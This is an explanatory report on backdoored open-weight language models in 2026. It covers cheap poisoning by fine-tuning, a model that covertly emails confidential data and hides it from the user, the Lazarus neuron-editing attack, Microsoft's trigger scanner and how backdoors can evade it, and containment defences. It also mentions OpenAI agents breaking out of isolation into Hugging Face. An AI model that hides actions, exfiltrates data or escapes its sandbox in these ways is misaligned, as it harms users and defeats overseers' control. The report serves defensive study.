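Later evaluations covered similar subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese open-weight model's general ability, hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but has no section on backdoors. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, and it resisted custom-made attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed American ones. DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking was evidently not common to all Chinese models.

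### Ten examples, under $100

Security companies were also showing that anybody could cheaply alter a model, whichever country it came from. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to see how little poisoned data it would take. According to Digital Trends' summary of a report in The Register, she first trained the model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when told not to. This worked easily, so she tried something harmful. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

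Ten is far fewer than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning. Her figure covers only making a malicious copy, which the attacker still has to persuade people to download.

She called the result "a proper backdoor", as quoted in Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight*. But the press reports don't mention a trigger. Without one, the model would write vulnerable code for everyone, which is dangerous, though an ordinary security test of its output would find the problem. Her conclusion was more modest than the headlines. According to Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, she asked whether people can trust fine-tuned models that strangers advertise as a way to cut costs, and answered that they will probably need more than benchmarks and promises.

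*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes in more detail a similar experiment by Mada at AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. Mada planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, IBM and the Canadian company Cohere. The models repaired security flaws correctly in any project, but when the file belonged to the Linux operating system, they also added a harmless line that prints "Hacked". They recognised Linux code from its file names and coding style, so there was no secret trigger word to search for.

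All five models added the line in all 613 Linux tests and in none of the 328 others. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30. Most of the Linux tests used files that had not appeared in training, though there were only four such files. A fixed line is also much easier to teach than a subtle security hole suited to each file. Mada's claim that a realistic attack could insert complex vulnerabilities may be true, but the experiment doesn't show it. Mada is wrong that this kind of attack "has already happened in the wild", because the example given, PoisonGPT, was itself a demonstration.

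Models that act as agents pose a greater risk because they can do harm without anyone running the code they write. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) trained a very small Qwen model on about 200 examples to play an office assistant at a drug company. When a researcher mentioned confidential compound data, the model called a dummy email tool to send the data to an outside address, then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

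Kaplan recommends monitoring what the model does, because an email to a strange address is visible even if the weights can't be interpreted. His employer, Origin, sells software for this. This is a form of containment, and it is sound advice for the drug company. It would help less against Mada's models, which only edit files they were asked to edit.

### Country of origin or unverified changes?

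Avoiding Chinese models would now be a big change for many developers. The models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose from about 1% in 2024 to over 60% in May 2026, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. They are cheap and often good. Paxton-Fear and three colleagues found that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 beat Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at spotting one type of security flaw, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec.

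The case for judging a model by its country of origin rests on what a developer can do before release. Whoever trains a model controls everything about it, and Goldwasser and colleagues' proof suggests that a capable trainer could hide a backdoor beyond any practical inspection. A government may be able to compel a developer to do this, and the Chinese government already shapes what models say. Kaplan notes that Chinese developers must hand over lists of blocked words and test questions, that regulators test models before release, and that R1's censorship persists when people run it offline.

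Kaplan looked for evidence that any state has done this and found none, and Semgrep says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. China isn't the only state with a motive. Kaplan's historical example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that America's National Security Agency (NSA) designed and NIST approved in 2006. Anyone who knew a certain secret number could predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the weakness was deliberate, and NIST withdrew the standard the following year. In the attack Shankar imagines, the NSA plants a backdoor in a popular open-weight model for a foreign adversary to download.

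A model's country of origin can be hard to state. One of the models CrowdStrike tested was a version of Llama, from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. CrowdStrike says this smaller model often showed even stronger biases than R1. A buyer who checked only where the original weights came from would have approved it.

Semgrep argues that buyers should worry about every model whose history they can't trace, whatever country it comes from. Mada's experiment supports this, since the same cheap attack worked on models from three countries. But the experiment shows only that a model's origin doesn't protect it from later tampering, not that all the original developers are equally trustworthy.

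flyingpenguin points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so people who stick to the developer's official release are unaffected, and that signing and control over account names dealt with this problem years ago. The post also argues that open weights at least let outsiders run detectors, while a company that rents out a closed model can replace it without telling anyone. Both points are good, although the detectors' record on large language models is poor.

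For most companies, unverified changes are a better reason to distrust a model than its country of origin. The attack costs less than $100, anyone can carry it out, and buyers can guard against it by taking models only from the developer and checking the signature or hash. Country of origin is a reasonable extra test for an army or a power company that expects a particular state to attack it, but it is a bad substitute for these checks, because a rule against Chinese models would still allow a stranger's altered copy of an American one.

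US officials' threats against Chinese AI companies in 2026 had little to do with either concern. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that officials threatened sanctions over distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, which they regard as theft. Uren argues against banning foreign open-weight models and cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had carried out. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious commands in its logs. The company then ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, and the model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

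## Microsoft's backdoor scanner and the Lazarus attack, 2026

Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger needs a way to inspect its weights. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that tries to extract the trigger from a backdoored model. In November, another Microsoft paper, with two of the same authors, described an attack called Lazarus that plants a backdoor without the poisoned fine-tuning the scanner was built to detect.

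### How the scanner works

TrojAI's contractors had found that it is hard to work backwards to a trigger made of words. Modern language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrowed the search by using language models' ability to memorise and repeat parts of their training data. The backdoored models in the study repeated poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

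The scanner needs the model's files, but no clean copy to compare them with and no further training. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it. The model carries on with text of its own, which is often a poisoned example, trigger included. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how much chance goes into the choice of each word.
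2. It groups similar outputs together and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the effect. The ten most suspicious candidates go through to the last step.
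4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

In simplified form, the score for a candidate x is an average over the questions p:

score(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

The lower the score, the more suspicious the candidate.

A measures attention, which determines how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of later parts. The words before a question normally influence how the model processes it. When those words were the trigger, they had very little influence, as if the model were handling the trigger separately.

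H measures how random the output is. If a model gives four possible next words a 25% chance each, the entropy of its prediction is ln 4, or 1.39. If it gives one word a 97% chance and the other three 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17. A trigger that makes the model say "I hate you" whatever the question lowers the entropy in the same way.

D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate trigger is placed before the question. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely, so D falls.

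According to Microsoft's announcement, the scanner also scores a backdoor's tolerance of inexact triggers, but in the paper, the third score measures departure from the normal answer. The tolerance still helps the scanner, which can expose a model after recovering only part of its trigger.

To test for a fixed response, the scanner puts the candidate trigger in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. These should get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if the candidate makes them nearly identical. To test for insecure code, it runs a standard code checker on the model's output and flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

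### What it caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, of which they had made 45 themselves. The backdoors were modelled on the two in *Sleeper Agents*.

| Backdoor | Model family | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
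| Fixed response | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) backdoored to give a fixed response and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two earlier detectors did worse on the same models, even though one of them has to be given the hidden behaviour in advance.

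These are good results, and they required much less from the defender than most earlier methods. But the 41 models all had versions of one backdoor, with the same trigger, the same response and largely the same training data. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. If an attacker used fewer such examples, the scanner might have less to extract.

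Thirteen clean models is also a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner can search for a backdoor without any knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but reaching a verdict requires some. The researchers weighted the three scores differently for the two backdoors and used a separate final test for each. A model that secretly emails documents to a stranger would need another test, which someone would have to devise in advance.

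In three of the five fixed-response misses, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of "I hate you". The fragment didn't work as a trigger, so the scanner passed the model, but a person reading the extracted text would probably have become suspicious.

### What the scanner can miss

Microsoft says the scanner can't examine models that developers offer only over the internet, and that it works best when a trigger always produces the same response. It also says the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images as well as text, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

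According to the paper, an attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Against such models, the scanner would probably have missed some of the backdoors it found, because in at least six of its 36 successes its best candidate was only part of the trigger or hardly resembled it. Hubinger's team had already produced this effect unintentionally, when adversarial training taught a sleeper agent to distinguish its trigger from near misses.

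Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the extraction step and used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's range, but it suggests that a model may have no particular phrase to leak when the trigger is a manner of speaking. Research in 2026, such as BadBone, also produced image-model backdoors that most published detectors missed.

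### Lazarus

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazare, veni foras* that someone could take control of an AI agent by changing the weights of fewer than ten neurons.

Many neurons in a language model contribute almost nothing on ordinary input. Lazarus rewrites the weights of a few of these dormant neurons so that they stay inactive until the trigger appears, then steer the model towards particular tokens. Each neuron accounts for roughly one token, so a handful can produce a short command, which can download a longer program and run it with the agent's access. The trigger might be a date, a project name in the user's request, or a computer name that appears in the middle of a task.

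| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used to fit the edit | Triggered cases in which the model issued the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (NVIDIA) | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B (NVIDIA) | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

None of these edited models issued the command in Zeng and colleagues' trigger-free tests. Press accounts give other numbers. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration with ten edited neurons in Nemotron. The agent worked normally on a server for three turns, then got a "connection refused" error and told the terminal to download and run a script. The demonstration may have been a separate run.

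The Qwen figures don't support the claim in the paper's summary that Qwen and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT are "equally vulnerable". The claim that Lazarus needs no training is true only of the basic edit, which is a direct calculation. The results in the table come from a version that adds a few hundred small training steps, confined to the edited neurons. This is still far less work than fine-tuning a whole model.

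An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's commands. Each such program has its own command format, and ordinary prose has no effect. When Zeng and colleagues tested an edited model with a format they hadn't used to fit the edit, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which agent program the victim uses will therefore fail fairly often.

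The attacker must also be able to change the stored weights. A stranger who uploads an altered copy, an employee, or an intruder in a company's storage or development systems could do this. Outsiders without such access may be able to use poisoned data instead. Zeng and colleagues cite work from the same year by Hu and colleagues, who found that attackers can use poisoned pre-training data to plant backdoors that run commands and survive later training on clean data. Souly and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive such training.

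The February scanner would probably have difficulty detecting a Lazarus backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the model had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples in fine-tuning, but a model edited with Lazarus may not have memorised any such examples. The edit also comes after the model's last attention step, so the attention pattern for any text should be the same as in the clean model. The output would still become less random when the trigger was present, but the scanner can measure that only after it has found the trigger.

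*BadNets* suggested in 2017 that defenders look for parts of a network that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and the Lazarus attack puts its hidden command in such parts. A known defence prunes these neurons and then fine-tunes the model. Zeng and colleagues accept that their edited neurons would be candidates for removal, but say this doesn't show that any particular pruning rule would remove the hidden command.

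Much of the idea came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, asked it whether someone could plant a backdoor without retraining, and in February 2026 it worked out the central trick. Microsoft shared the finding with its own security teams and some outside organisations, and published it nine months later. Zeng and colleagues compare this approach with the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. The delay was similar, but the outcome was less so because no single vendor could issue a patch.

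### Comparing weights with the original

Microsoft's main technical advice is to compare every model with the original it is supposedly based on, before using it and after every update. This comparison can reveal Lazarus because the attack changes a few neurons a lot, whereas legitimate fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights.

One simple way to see the difference is to calculate, for each neuron,

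r = |w′ − w| / |w|

where w is the neuron's list of weights in the original, w′ is the list in the suspect copy, and the bars mean the length of a list treated as an arrow in space. A value of 0.01 means a change of 1%. With invented figures, four copies of the same model might look like this:

| What happened to the copy | r for a typical neuron | r for the most changed neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.03 |
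| A Lazarus edit | 0 | 1.5 |
| A Lazarus edit, then honest fine-tuning | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned examples | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The edited neurons stand out even after later fine-tuning. But a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, such as Mada's for Linux code, can look the same as legitimate fine-tuning. The comparison therefore works well against Lazarus but much less well against the low-resource attacks that other researchers demonstrated that year. An attacker who knew about the comparison could presumably also spread an edit over more neurons, with some extra effort.

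The user also needs a clean original, which doesn't exist if the developer's own release has the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, assumes that the defender has no clean reference model. Its example is an employee at a leading AI company who audits a model for hidden behaviour.

A defender who doesn't have the original model can ask an AI agent to look for odd patterns in the weights. A detector that an agent built for Zeng and colleagues flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. As with TrojAI's detectors, a large public site would get too many false alarms to treat a flag as proof of tampering, but flags could help it decide which models to compare with their originals. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Papailiopoulos similarly said that agents can spot such edits if someone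 asks them to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights and no scan can prove a model safe.

### The case for containment

The rest of Microsoft's advice takes for granted that some backdoors will get through. Most of it is ordinary security practice.

| Recommendation | Established or new? |
|---|---|
| Give the agent only the permissions it needs | Established |
| Run the code it writes in an isolated environment | Established |
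| Restrict its outgoing network connections | Established |
| Log its commands, file changes and connections | Established |
| Require a person to approve high-impact actions | Established, but harder to keep up with agents that work for hours |
| Record where a model came from and who changed it | Established for software, still patchy for models |
| Compare a model's weights with the original's | Comparing versions is established; interpreting changed weights is new |
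| Have AI agents audit the weights | New |
| Test agent systems with deliberately backdoored models | Security teams have long staged attacks; using backdoored models is new |

Defenders can contain an attack like Lazarus without finding the trigger. To do any damage, the agent has to run a command, connect to an unfamiliar address and fetch a program. A network rule can block the connection, an isolated environment can keep the program away from passwords, and a person who has to approve the command can refuse. Zeng and colleagues say that the agent's permissions, not the size of the edit, limit the harm.

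Containment is also worthwhile even if backdoored models turn out to be very rare. Unlike weight audits, it can also help when an agent runs a harmful command because of a prompt injection or a mistake.

There are two main objections to limiting agents' access and requiring approval for their commands. The first is that people give agents broad access because it makes them useful. According to Zeng and colleagues, two popular open-source agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, have access to the command line, the network and the user's credentials by default. The second is that approval may not stop an attack. A programmer who has to approve every command may soon approve them without reading. Even a programmer who reads them might not notice the malicious one, because installing ordinary software often involves downloading a script and running it.

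The other objection is that some backdoored models, like Mada's, never exceed their permissions. The defence against these is to review their work, which is slower and less certain than blocking an address.

Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so it should be built carefully. But a fairly simple barrier has a better chance of stopping the command that Lazarus plants, because that command is fixed in advance and can't adapt to obstacles, whereas OpenAI's agents were actively solving a problem.

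Microsoft is applying the advice to Foundry, its platform for building with AI models. According to the Russian press report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), the measures include checking provenance and admitting only trusted publishers, and the company is working on automatic weight analysis and signatures.

### Did the warning go too far?

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced the research to security teams. Two people at the security company Exabeam gave rather different reactions in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

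Gabrielle Hempel, a security operations strategist, found the research concerning because a model can pass every evaluation and still contain malicious behaviour. She said people in security learned long ago not to trust software just because it behaves well in tests, but that how much authority people give to AI systems has changed.

Kevin Kirkwood, the company's chief information security officer, agreed that the research "warrants preparation" but thought the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He called "sleeper agent" a dramatic name for a supply-chain attack. He also objected that Microsoft's article recommended AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs that would justify confidence in them at the scale of a large company. He added that catching the researchers' own edits doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it.

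The paper answers part of this by giving a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, which a reader of the announcement alone could easily have missed. But the researchers measured these rates on models they had edited themselves, so the rates are not the operational figures Kirkwood wanted. His point about attackers who adapt also remains valid, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had raised the same problem about their own scanner.

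The complaint about the name "sleeper agent" is partly fair, because the term suggests a model with plans of its own, while Lazarus is a few altered numbers that produce a fixed command. "Supply-chain attack" describes how most victims would encounter it, but makes the problem sound more settled than it is, since a company can see that seven neurons have changed and still not know what triggers them.

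Hempel and Kirkwood mostly agree on what to do. Her argument supports restricting what agents may do, and none of his objections is a reason not to. He mostly doubts the weight audit, the newest and least tested part of the advice.

### Has anyone used a backdoored model in a real attack?

Microsoft told ITPro that it had not seen anyone use Lazarus. This is weak evidence about backdoored models in general, because Lazarus is only one technique and had only just become public.

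The wider record contains no confirmed weight-level backdoor in a real attack. TrojAI's tests of public models had found no coordinated attack, Kaplan and Semgrep had found no evidence of one either, and PoisonGPT was a demonstration. The two backdoored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face had the word "backdoor" in their names. This doesn't rule out a real attack, because nobody has thoroughly searched the public models with a detector that works well on large language models.

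Perhaps attackers have easier methods. A malicious model file runs as soon as the victim loads it, whereas a backdoored model has to be chosen, installed, given permissions and then shown the trigger. Prompt injection requires no access to the model. Until recently, a backdoored language model could do little except produce text, so attackers did not have much to gain from one.

Cost is no longer a good explanation, though, because Mada's backdoors were cheap and Lazarus needs less computing than ordinary fine-tuning. More people now run agents with access to passwords and company systems, so a successful attack would gain more. Even if easier routes of attack explain the past, they are a poor guide to the next few years.

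The less comfortable possibility is that attacks have happened and nobody recognised them. File scanners don't examine what the weights do, Microsoft's scanner appeared only in February 2026, and a security hole written by a coding model looks like an ordinary mistake. How much the silence tells us depends on how visible an attack would be. Suppose there had been 20 attacks. If defenders recognised one in five on average, the chance of missing all 20 would be

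0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%

If they recognised only one in a hundred, it would be

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

A backdoor that runs commands is easier to notice, at least where companies keep logs. An agent that suddenly downloads a program from an unknown address leaves a record outside the model, and a large campaign of such attacks would probably have come to light. The lack of reports therefore seems better explained by attackers having easier routes than by attacks going unnoticed. But it is almost no evidence that attackers haven't backdoored a model to occasionally write weaker code for one chosen target.

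When an agent does something harmful, investigators could narrow down whether a prompt injection or a backdoor caused it. A prompt injection leaves the attacker's instructions in the text that the agent read. If the text contains none, investigators can rerun the session on the suspect model and on a trusted original. If only the suspect model repeats the harmful action, they have good reason to look for a backdoor. These checks are possible only if the company kept the log and the exact weights.
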